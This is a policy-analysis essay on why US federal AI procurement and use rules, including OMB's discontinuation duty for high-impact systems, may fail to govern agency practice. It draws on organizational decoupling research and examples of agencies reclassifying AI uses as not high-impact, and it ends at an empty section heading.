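# Why government AI procurement rules fail to govern what agencies deploy, and what makes a duty to stop using a system binding

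## What the rules tell agencies to do, and when to stop

Government AI procurement rules are the written requirements that public agencies must meet when they buy and use artificial intelligence. They cover how an agency chooses a product, what goes into the contract, how much testing a system needs and who may approve it. Some include a discontinuation requirement, under which the agency must switch a system off if it lacks the required safeguards or if nobody can reduce its risks enough. United States federal agencies have worked under such a requirement since 2024, but it is less clear how far they act on it. Organizational sociologists use the term decoupling for a lasting gap between an organization's formal rules and what it does or achieves. AI purchases seem prone to decoupling because the agency that wants a system usually also judges whether it meets the rules.

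The federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the two main memoranda on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), or M-25-22, governs how they buy it. Faster adoption was a major aim. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB was asking agencies to deploy AI faster, but also to refuse or shut down high-risk systems that lacked safeguards.

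### Who takes part in a purchase

Suppose an agency that pays benefits wants software to flag applications that look fraudulent. The program office, which runs the benefit and will use the tool every day, identifies the need. A contracting officer, the official with legal authority to commit the government to a contract, runs the competition, signs the deal and makes any later changes to it. The vendor builds the system or resells someone else's, and often knows far more about the model than the agency does.

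Each agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI compliance. Under M-25-21, the officer keeps the use case inventory (the agency's published list of its AI uses), sets up the process for deciding which uses are risky, and can grant waivers, which are written decisions excusing a system from one or more requirements. The officer must also promote AI adoption across the agency. A White House fact sheet, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The post existed before M-25-21, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* counted at least 57 agencies that had filled it by July 2024.

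Two auditors can examine an AI system and publish what they find. An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates waste and misconduct, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's audit body and sits outside the executive branch.

### From need to contract

Vought's M-25-22 divides a purchase into six stages, from identifying requirements to closing out the contract. The agency starts by convening a cross-functional team, which lists the risks. For the fraud tool, the team would probably include staff from acquisition, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and legal. The agency must also identify reasonably foreseeable uses and, "to the greatest extent practicable", initially determine whether the system is likely to host high-impact uses, which trigger the safeguards.

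Next, during market research, the agency should seek demonstrations in conditions close to the real ones. In the solicitation, which invites vendors to bid, it must disclose a high-impact use when practicable and tell vendors what documentation they must provide. An agency that knows nothing about how a model was trained will struggle to write an impact assessment of it later. Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the proposed systems to the greatest extent practicable, and should look for risks that the team missed.

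Where applicable, the contract must then contain terms on data and intellectual property, privacy, dependence on a single vendor, compliance with M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact uses, and continued testing. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see. It may let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate", but must then watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a vendor roll back a new version that performs worse than the standard.

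Before the fraud tool goes live, an agency official must grant it an authorization to operate, the security approval that federal information systems need. OMB treats that approval as separate from the acceptance of AI risk, so the tool could hold a valid authorization and still lack the AI safeguards.

Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it for emerging risks to privacy and civil rights, and should periodically review whether it is worth its cost. M-25-22 is weaker on ending a system's use, since agencies should set criteria for retiring it only "where practicable". Vought listed changes in cost, agency needs, vendor requirements and model performance as possible reasons to reconsider. Missing safeguards are not on that list, and no required contract term gives the agency a right to suspend the system. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing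 agency, has since written such a right for language models. Its clause, effective October 19, 2026, lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), but an agency can choose not to use that power.

M-25-22 covers only some purchases. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after its signing, or from about the start of October 2025, and to older contracts once the agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, and AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. In December 2025, OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, which requires vendors of language models to supply documentation of training, risks and test scores, and which expires after two years, according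 to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has found that layering AI guidance on top of the general acquisition rules leaves agencies and vendors unsure when in a purchase they should assess risk.

### Which systems are high-impact

Nearly everything in M-25-21 that could stop a system depends on one classification. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or ..." with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

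- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. However, a system used in a sensitive process can fall outside the high-impact category if its output is not a principal basis for what the agency decides.

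OMB also listed fifteen groups of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical danger: safety-critical functions of infrastructure, robots and vehicles that could injure people, weapons and active defense, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment whose failure would be dangerous. Others concern the state's power over individuals, including medical diagnosis and the allocation of care, identification of criminal suspects, social media monitoring by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals, face recognition in public places, limits on protected speech, and federal hiring and firing. The list also includes translation when the result directly informs an agency decision. The fraud tool falls under "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services".

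Agencies can rebut the presumption. "An appropriate agency official" can determine that a use on the list does not meet the definition, and must notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the determination at any time and must give it to OMB on request.

M-25-21 defines the category using the phrase "a principal basis", but in a footnote to M-25-22, OMB restated the definition with "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but presumably only one primary basis. A purchasing team that read only its own memorandum might conclude that a fraud score, weighed alongside a caseworker's findings, falls outside the category. The footnote attributes its definition to M-25-21, so the broader wording ought to govern. The category remains the working test. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported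 that the government's personnel agency was still using it to sort hiring tools in August 2026.

### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks. If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it must test by other means, such as sending queries to the system and observing the outputs.
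2. Complete an AI impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train the people who operate the system, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
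7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

Most of the required analysis goes into the impact assessment, where the agency records the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, and the costs. A reviewer from within the agency who took no part in development then reads the assessment and notes concerns or gaps. The last step is risk acceptance, in which a named official signs a decision to use the system despite its known remaining risks. That official must receive the reviewer's comments, but nothing in the text lets the reviewer block the decision.

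OMB wants agencies to place risk acceptance at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to assign it to officials who answer for the mission outcome of the AI use. For the fraud tool, that could easily be a manager in the program office that asked for it. This is defensible because such a manager understands the work and cannot blame a distant committee if something goes wrong, but the manager also has the most to lose from a shutdown.

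OMB sets no passing threshold for any of the seven practices. For example, it does not specify an error rate above which a fraud detector fails. No outside technical standard supplies these thresholds either. The law firm Wiley noted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025) that M-25-21 does not refer to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. Agencies largely judge for themselves whether a test was adequate.

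### The duty to stop

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, 365 days after signing, to implement the minimum practices for their high-impact uses and document that they had done so. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

Vought gave two related instructions in the main body of M-25-21. When high-impact AI is not performing "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the risks cannot be properly mitigated, the agency must stop using it. So a system can fall under the duty because its paperwork is missing, it works badly, or its risks cannot be reduced enough.

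The wording is mandatory, but it does not define "safely" or set a deadline for the shutdown. Some latitude makes sense, because abruptly stopping a system that helps run a clinic or a traffic network could hurt people. But an agency could describe a very long wind-down as a safe one. The duty applies to the "AI functionality", so the benefits agency could turn off the fraud score and keep the claims software around it. Agencies and their chief AI officers share responsibility for the requirement, but the text does not expressly require any one official to order the shutdown.

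OMB had already tried this in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered M-24-10. The memo required agencies to apply minimum practices to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI by December 1, 2024, or stop using it until it complied. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver. The companion memo on purchasing, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), numbered M-24-18, gave agencies until November 1, 2024 to identify the affected contracts and until December 1 to modify new and existing ones, according to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024).

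The 2025 memoranda replaced both and merged the two risk categories into one. As FedScoop pointed out, agencies should already have halted non-compliant uses in December 2024, but the new memoranda gave them another year. They also loosened control over exemptions from the category. Under M-24-10, a listed use could be exempted only if the chief AI officer personally decided, based on a documented risk assessment, that it was not risky, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

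### Pilots, waivers and exclusions

A pilot program is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets four conditions. It must be limited in scale and duration, though OMB set no maximum for either. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot and track the certification centrally. People who interact with the system must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, "when possible". The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

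Waivers have tighter conditions. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific system only after a written determination, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The determination must find either that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is much easier to claim for a tool that staff already depend on. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

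Some of the government's most consequential AI falls outside these rules. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding military forces. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for their other AI either, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must follow the minimum practices outside national security systems, but it does not have to inventory its individual AI uses, so the public has no inventory against which to check its compliance.

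### Who verifies each step

| Step | Who carries it out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a listed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official" | The chief AI officer, who receives written notice; OMB on request |
| Contract terms on safeguards | The contracting agency | The same agency |
| Security authorization | An agency official | No further check in the AI memoranda |
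| Testing before deployment | The agency, or the vendor under its supervision | The agency |
| Impact assessment | The agency | A reviewer from the same agency |
| Risk acceptance | An official at the "lowest appropriate level" | No one named |
| Monitoring in use | The agency | The chief AI officer, through a process that he or she sets up |
| Pilot | The office running it | The chief AI officer, who certifies it |
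| Waiver | The chief AI officer | The same officer, yearly; OMB receives a report |
| Discontinuation | The agency | The chief AI officer, as part of general oversight |

OMB is the only body outside the agency with a regular role in this scheme. It receives inventories, compliance plans and waiver reports, and it can ask for evidence of the minimum practices in "periodic accountability reviews". M-25-21 sets no schedule for those reviews and does not require OMB's approval for a waiver.

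Neither memorandum assigns any task to inspectors general or the GAO. Neither mentions inspectors general, and the GAO appears only once, in a footnote to M-25-21 on the legal meaning of "agency", which excludes the GAO. Inspectors general and the GAO keep their audit powers under other laws, so they can choose to examine the fraud tool, but a missed deadline or expired waiver does not require them to.

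Under these memoranda, an agency that keeps a non-compliant system running also loses no money, and no official faces a stated sanction. An applicant whom the fraud tool wrongly flags can use whatever human review and appeal the agency provides. OMB added in another footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

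## How organizations adopt rules without following them

An agency that mostly checks its own AI could still follow the rules faithfully, but organizations in that position often do not. Sociologists have studied why for almost fifty years, and much of their work goes back to one theoretical article, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why modern organizations keep adding offices, policies and procedures when researchers who looked at the actual work found that these often did little to control it.

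### Why an organization adopts a rule it will not follow

Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organization's formal structure (its departments, positions, programs and written policies) from its day-to-day work. They accepted the usual explanation that formal structure exists because complicated work needs coordination, but they added another. Laws, professions, courts and public opinion define what a proper organization has, and organizations adopt those features to look proper. They called these shared ideas "myths", meaning that people take a feature's value for granted whether or not it works.

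One of their examples was a No Smoking sign, which protects a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Another was an econometric analysis that no one reads or believes. It can still reassure investors, and after a failure managers can produce it as evidence that they were prudent. An AI impact assessment could plausibly serve an agency in both ways.

Such features bring legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organization as proper and competent. Legitimacy brings money and a better chance of survival. Meyer and Rowan thought this mattered most where outsiders struggle to judge an organization's output. A high school graduate, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. They included government bureaucracies, schools and research units among these organizations.

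Rules can be hard to apply in daily work. A general rule may not fit a particular case, as when a mandated curriculum doesn't suit the students in the room. Following a rule also takes time without helping anyone get through the day's cases. And because rules come from different sources, they can contradict each other. Federal agencies face this conflict because OMB demands both speed and safeguards.

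Meyer and Rowan considered four ways out and found a drawback in each:

- The organization can refuse the rule, but then it loses the legitimacy and may be unable to prove that its own way is more efficient.
- It can follow the rule rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, which soon frustrates everyone who needs those dealings.
- It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, which undermines its standing.
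- It can promise reform, but this concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate.

On their account, organizations instead separate the structure from the work. Managers leave practical decisions to professionals and do not check them closely. They also keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients". Organizations in the same industry therefore look alike on paper, but their practices differ widely.

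This arrangement depends on trust, which Meyer and Rowan called "the logic of confidence and good faith". Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job and tactfully overlooks signs that they aren't. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, since staff may sincerely believe in the organization and work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They also took no position on whether such organizations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones.

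Inspection can expose the gap between an organization's rules and its practice, so organizations try to minimize inspection or turn it into a ceremony. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is more stable than constant checking. Meyer and Rowan observed that US federal authorities usually evaluated social programs they only partly controlled, not those they ran entirely themselves. OMB reviews agencies' AI on no fixed schedule, which leaves room for the same habit.

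Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, summarize Brunsson and Olsen's (1993) study of a radical public-sector reform at Swedish Rail. Management expected near chaos, but the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. Operational departments cooperated more willingly because the reform barely touched their work, and this made it easier for management to keep deciding on reforms.

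All of this assumes that policymakers want organizations to carry out their rules. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question that assumption in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, arguing that policymakers may expect only ceremonial adoption. If so, an agency that files the forms and changes nothing is giving its superiors roughly what they wanted. The text of OMB's memoranda cannot show how much this applies to AI.

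Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and suggestions for research, not data. Later studies have confirmed that decoupling exists in colleges and corporations as well as railways. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson concluded that researchers had done surprisingly little to confirm some of the theory's core causal claims. It seems safer to treat the theory as a good description of a common pattern than as a proven explanation of it.

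### When people follow the rule and it still fails

In 1977 an organization could often keep outsiders away from its daily work. Demands for accountability and transparency have grown since then. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that these demands have shifted the typical gap from policy-practice decoupling, in which an organization adopts a rule but does not carry it out, to means-ends decoupling, in which it carries out the rule without getting the intended result. They considered means-ends decoupling more prevalent and consequential.

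In *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed 60 articles on decoupling, building on Bromley and Powell. Policy-practice decoupling goes with weak monitoring, weak evaluation and few sanctions. Means-ends decoupling appears where monitoring is strong enough to make people act but nobody can see clearly whether the action helps. For instance, the British police service introduced part-time working but ended up with only marginally more part-time posts.

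Bromley and Powell expected that when organizations try to monitor work whose results are hard to trace, their internal structures become more complicated, they constantly reform themselves, and they divert resources from their core goals.

Opaque fields are especially prone to this. According to Jabbouri and colleagues, Wijen (2014) identified three features that make a field opaque: causes are tangled, so nobody knows which action produces which effect; outsiders cannot see what people do; and practices vary so much that no one can tell which to copy. Rule-makers respond with detailed rules, incentives and best practices. These raise compliance, but their rigidity leaves people less able to adapt to each case. Past a certain point, stricter compliance may therefore achieve less of the intended result.

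Government AI seems to fit this description fairly well. The harm a fraud detector does depends on its data, the score at which it flags a case, and what caseworkers do next, all of which differ between agencies. These differences are a reason to measure results, and they weaken the case for prescribing every step in advance.

Both kinds of decoupling can occur in the same field at once. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly selected charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked about strategic plans. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. Some had written one because a funder required it, while others hoped to manage better. Some never put the plan into practice, and others made planning a routine but struggled to connect it with their purposes. The documents they called strategic plans also varied widely. A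 count of completed AI impact assessments could hide just as much variety.

### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

In Michael Power's account in *The Audit Society* (1997), which Bromley and colleagues discuss, audits spread through organizations while remaining only loosely related to what the organizations are for. One visible sign of this decoupling is that organizations set up audit committees and appoint audit officers to manage the audit. The audits do take place, but an auditor who deals mainly with these committees and officers learns about their records and may learn little about the organization's work. An AI compliance office that exists to answer OMB's questions could have this effect, even if its staff are conscientious.

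Lauren Edelman, who studied employers under US civil rights law, argued that organizations can change what the law requires of them. Antidiscrimination statutes are vague about what employers must do, and employers responded by creating grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and antiharassment policies. According to *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), these structures first became symbols of compliance inside organizations and then influenced judges. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity because part of the law's meaning comes from the organizations it is supposed to regulate.

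*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) traces how judges first mentioned structures such as grievance procedures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had broken the law. Eventually judges deferred to these structures, so an employer could answer a charge of discrimination by pointing to its grievance procedure, even if the procedure did little for employees.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, applying Edelman's theory to financial regulation, identified three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for organizations. M-25-21 has at least the first two. The parallel is imperfect because judges were central to Edelman's theory, and the memorandum gives the public no rights to enforce in court. If a similar process happens with federal AI, OMB staff, inspectors general or congressional auditors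 are more likely than judges to come to accept a completed template as sufficient.

### One impact assessment that fails in three ways

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud detection tool flags 1,000 applications a month, 300 of them from honest applicants.

In the simplest form of policy-practice decoupling, an agency's policy requires an impact assessment, but nobody writes one, and the agency keeps using the tool after the deadline. Anyone who asks for the assessment will discover that it doesn't exist.

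In another version, the agency completes the assessment. It records the 300 false alarms and finds that people with irregular earnings account for most of them. The internal reviewer notes a concern. The manager who runs the program reads it, accepts the risk and changes nothing, although nobody has tried to reduce the errors. The agency can now report a finished assessment, but it still hasn't carried out the rule, which also covers reducing the risks. This is also policy-practice decoupling, but someone would have to compare the assessment with what the manager did to find it.

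Now suppose the manager takes the finding seriously and requires a trained caseworker to review every flag, and log the reason, before the agency refuses an application. Staff follow the procedure each time, but they see the fraud score before they open the file, have a few minutes per case, and overturn only 10 of the 300 false alarms. The agency still refuses the other 290 honest applicants. This is means-ends decoupling. An inspector who used a checklist to confirm that staff followed the procedure would miss the problem, because finding it requires investigating a sample of the refused applications.

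The agency might respond to this finding by adding a second reviewer and another form, which is the perpetual reform Bromley and Powell described. If the second reviewer sees the same score and has the same few minutes, the agency will spend more money for roughly the same result. The manager could also argue that 290 wrongful refusals are within the rules, because there is no error threshold to meet.

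### Evasion and muddling through

An agency that adopts rules without following them may not have planned to do so. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) examined whether such gaps were deliberate at multinational corporations. They chose 17 firms in seven sectors and matched them in pairs or threes. The firms in each group were in the same industry and had similar size and geographic reach, but differed in how far they carried out their policies on corporate social responsibility. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they conducted 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions.

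The firms looked nearly the same on paper. All 17 mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethical codes, and reported on their social and environmental performance. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct. The one that had not joined was among the firms that did the most in practice.

Crilly and colleagues then looked for combinations of four conditions that went with decoupling or implementation:

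- whether a firm could hide its practices, which they judged by comparing outsiders' ratings of firms with those of a specialist agency
- whether outsiders agreed on what firms in the sector should do
- whether the firm's executives saw the policy mainly as an opportunity or as a way to reduce risk and cost
- whether those executives agreed with each other about the firm's responsibilities

Three firms deliberately decoupled their practices from their policies. They could hide what they did, and their executives had little interest in the policy beyond reducing risk. In all three, the responsibility unit was part of communications or corporate relations. The compliance executive at a mining firm described wanting colleagues to take safety and the environment more seriously, but said such concerns were out of scope because "the bottom line is strictly financial".

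Another three muddled through. Outsiders wanted different things from them, their own managers disagreed, and headquarters left implementation to regions or business units. Crilly and colleagues found little sign of deception. At one technology company, an environmental campaigner who had visited its factories in China thought headquarters itself lacked information about conditions there. Unlike deliberate evasion, muddling through doesn't require secrecy.

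Firms also carried out their policies for different reasons. In some firms, managers saw a business opportunity and wanted outsiders' trust, while in others they shared a view of what the firm owed society and built it into routine. Disagreement among managers accompanied both kinds of decoupling, but one food company whose executives disagreed widely still implemented its policy because they saw a commercial benefit.

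The combinations of conditions associated with decoupling accounted for only a little more than half of it, with a coverage score of 0.58 out of 1. Two extractive companies in the sample had identical scores on all four conditions, yet one implemented its policy thoroughly and the other did not. The policies were also voluntary commitments by private firms, and a federal agency under a binding instruction might behave differently.

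Still, the distinction affects which remedies will work for AI. Publishing information about a non-compliant tool should make it harder for a program office to hide it, but if headquarters does not know which tools its field offices use, the published information will mostly have the same gaps. In that case, the agency first needs someone at the center who can find the systems and decide how the rule applies to each.

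### How a decoupled rule can take hold

Decoupling does not always last. Tilcsik's *From ritual to reality* (2010) used interviews and archival data from 2004 to 2008 to study a post-communist government agency that distributed public funds. According to Jabbouri and colleagues' summary, the ideology of powerful leaders affected both how far the agency decoupled its rules from its practice and whether the gap persisted. An agency can begin to follow a rule it adopted only for show if people who believe in the rule come to hold power.

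Edelman (1992) found another mechanism. Organizations had at first set up civil rights offices largely for show, but the employees who staffed them tried to do the job anyway. They elaborated the rules, worked out what compliance meant, and over time changed what the organization did. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that most people refuse to see themselves as merely ceremonial. A chief AI officer appointed to satisfy OMB might similarly start asking difficult questions about the fraud tool.

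This is compatible with Edelman's argument that symbolic structures weaken the law, because the same office can push an organization to do more than it intended and persuade outsiders to ask for less. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the office can change decisions or only document them.

An empty compliance program can also do harm. In another study that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review, MacLean and Behnam (2010) described a company that had separated its compliance program from its sales practices. The program gave the company legitimacy, but nobody used it to check the salespeople. Unsound practices spread until the company could no longer contain them, and it lost that legitimacy. This case suggests that an agency's safeguards could also do harm if they exist only on paper.

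### Other explanations for the same gap

So far this section has used "decoupling" to mean both the gap between rules and practice and an explanation for it, and the two should be kept separate. An agency could lack safeguards because it wants to appear compliant, because it is short of staff, because it is confused by the rule, or because it reasonably declines to pay for a safeguard that is not worth its cost. Compliance figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, since missing safeguards are consistent with all four. The explanations differ in what they imply about which systems comply, when they comply, and what happens after a change.

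| Explanation | Who complies | When | After the agency adds staff | After outsiders add scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting legitimacy (Meyer and Rowan) | Offices whose work the rule barely disturbs, or whose leaders believe in it | Around deadlines and inspections, mostly on paper | More documents; practice changes only if the new staff gain influence | Documents improve first; practice improves if outsiders examine the work itself |
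| Lack of staff | Larger and better-funded agencies | As staff become free, with simple systems first | The backlog falls fairly quickly | Little improvement, or staff neglect other work to answer questions |
| Unclear rules | Offices with obvious cases or good advice | After someone settles the meaning | Little change unless the new staff can settle it | Practice converges if reviewers interpret the rule consistently |
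| Reasonable refusal | Offices for which the safeguard is cheap or the danger is large | When costs fall or the danger grows | Improvement only where staff make the safeguard cheaper | The agency defends its reasons openly and keeps the system |

Lack of staff is clearly one reason organizations don't follow the rules they adopt. Bromley and colleagues attribute unimplemented policies to a lack of "will or capacity", and some charities in their study did not have the skills to use management tools. But capacity does not explain why similar organizations behave differently. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines large US corporations that announced plans to buy back their own shares. Some did not carry out the plans, and this decoupling was more common where top executives had power over their boards. These firms are unlikely to have lacked the staff to buy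 shares. Similarly, if an agency found the people to complete an AI system's security authorization but not its impact assessment, that would suggest lack of staff was not the whole explanation.

Vagueness explains weak or inconsistent compliance better than it explains a complete failure to comply. Two offices could honestly disagree on whether a fraud score is "a principal basis" for a decision, but an instruction to complete an impact assessment is harder to misunderstand. Crilly and colleagues also found that conflicting expectations were not enough to produce decoupling. Technology was among the sectors in which outsiders disagreed most about what firms owed to society, yet one technology company implemented its policy consistently because its managers agreed with one another.

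This literature usually gives too little sympathy to organizations that have good reasons not to follow a rule. Meyer and Rowan themselves thought that general rules are often wrong for particular situations. Westphal and Zajac studied long-term pay plans for chief executives and found that firms that adopted the plans late, under outside pressure, were less likely to implement them than firms that had adopted early. Organizations that doubt a practice works may be right. An agency might sensibly resist months of testing for a tool that does little harm and helps people get their benefits sooner.

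An agency with a good reason to refuse the required safeguards can lawfully seek a waiver, and should be fairly willing to do so. If a system has neither the safeguards nor a waiver, that is some evidence that the agency had no good reason to refuse. The evidence is not conclusive, because seeking a waiver takes work and attracts attention, and officials may stay silent to avoid bearing that burden personally.

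The evidence is mixed on whether scrutiny reduces decoupling, which matters a great deal for a discontinuation requirement. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research in which companies with close government ties were reluctant to decouple if the government might monitor them. But they also cite findings that organizations decouple more under strong coercion, and more still when they distrust whoever is applying it. Short and Toffel (2010) studied 7,274 US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act. Jabbouri and colleagues summarize the study as finding that facilities were more likely to comply in substance where legal regulation was strong and the threat of sanction was lower.

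That result suggests a problem for the federal approach to AI. An office that admits to missing safeguards risks a large penalty, since it may have to switch off a tool it depends on, while an office that stays quiet is unlikely to be caught, because OMB has set no schedule for checking. Factories under an outside regulator differ from agencies that largely police themselves, but self-policing would seem to make the problem worse.

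## Avoiding the rule by classifying a system as lower risk

An office that depends on an AI tool without the required safeguards can decide that the tool is not high-impact, rather than admit the problem or stay quiet about it. The seven minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, so a tool outside that category cannot violate them, and the duty to discontinue never applies to it.

Classifying a system as not high-impact is also easier than getting a waiver, which only the chief AI officer can grant and must recertify every year. If a use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, an official can take it out of the category by sending that officer a written notice, which does not need to be renewed. The main outside check is that OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and the reason for it, as far as law and policy allow. If a use is not on the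 list, the official does not have to send a notice.

### A fraud score and the "principal basis" test

For example, a benefits agency's fraud tool may contribute to a decision to refuse someone benefits. The refusal clearly has a significant effect on that person, so the tool's classification depends on whether its score is "a principal basis" for the refusal.

The program's manager could argue that the tool isn't high-impact because its score only tells caseworkers which applications to examine. A caseworker then opens the file, compares the applicant's stated earnings with the records, and signs the refusal. The manager could say that the refusal rests on the earnings records, and that the score only helped someone find them. OMB partly supports this argument, since it lets AI in a sensitive process fall outside the high-impact category on this ground. Its list of purposes presumed to be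 high-impact also covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. The manager could therefore claim that the tool was never presumed high-impact, which makes the presumption close to circular.

But a caseworker's signature does not by itself take a use out of the category, and OMB also counts risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision. The classification depends on how much the caseworker adds beyond the score. In the earlier example, caseworkers overturned only 10 of 300 false alarms. The other 290 applicants were honest, so their refusals seem to have rested on the score.

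The manager has also chosen to analyze the most convenient decision. If the agency withholds payment on every flagged application until a caseworker reviews it, the score alone causes the delay, because no one exercises judgment before the payment is withheld.

### How agencies have used the test

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the broadest figures on changes of label. It matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. The 2024 inventory used the label "rights- or safety-impacting", which "high-impact" later replaced. Of the matched uses with the earlier label, 85% (175 uses) kept a high-impact designation, and agencies downgraded 32. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the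 Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. Agencies upgraded eight other uses, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

The 85% figure suggests that most agencies did not use the new rules to empty the category. But only about 207 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024 appear in the matched set, partly because some agencies don't give their uses lasting identifiers. Agencies may have retired, renamed or dropped the other 144 or so. If an agency renamed a use and removed its label, the change would not count as a downgrade.

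Downgrades outnumbered upgrades four to one. Agencies may have been avoiding safeguards, but the rule had also become somewhat narrower, which could produce the same pattern. The Biden-era definition already used the phrase "a principal basis", but its list of uses presumed to qualify included AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes. An agency could honestly have flagged an influential tool in 2024 and concluded in 2025 that it no longer qualified.

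Some agencies are far from the average. The Department of Health and Human Services listed nearly 450 uses in its 2025 inventory and marked two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* High-impact uses made up 59% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' inventory. None of the four uses that Health and Human Services had flagged the year before appeared as high-impact in its new inventory. One of the four was a system from the data company Palantir that helps staff review information about children separated from their parents. The department explained that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that its outputs were not a principal basis for decisions.

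This reasoning treats extraction as harmless, which is doubtful. If software leaves a parent's details out of a summary, the caseworker who relies on it may never learn of them. The department used nearly the same wording for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children released from its care. The 2024 entry for a very similar tool said the AI would recommend which reports to handle first, but the 2025 entry did not mention prioritization. The department may have removed that function or only changed the description.

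Homeland Security relied more openly on classifying systems as lower risk. Its January 2026 inventory marked 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department said that most of the 46 only supported decisions. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that pulls information from warrants and criminal records for deportation officers. The department argued that its outputs were "limited to normalized address data", but those addresses may well determine whose homes officers visit, even if they don't determine who is deportable.

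### Changes around the deadline

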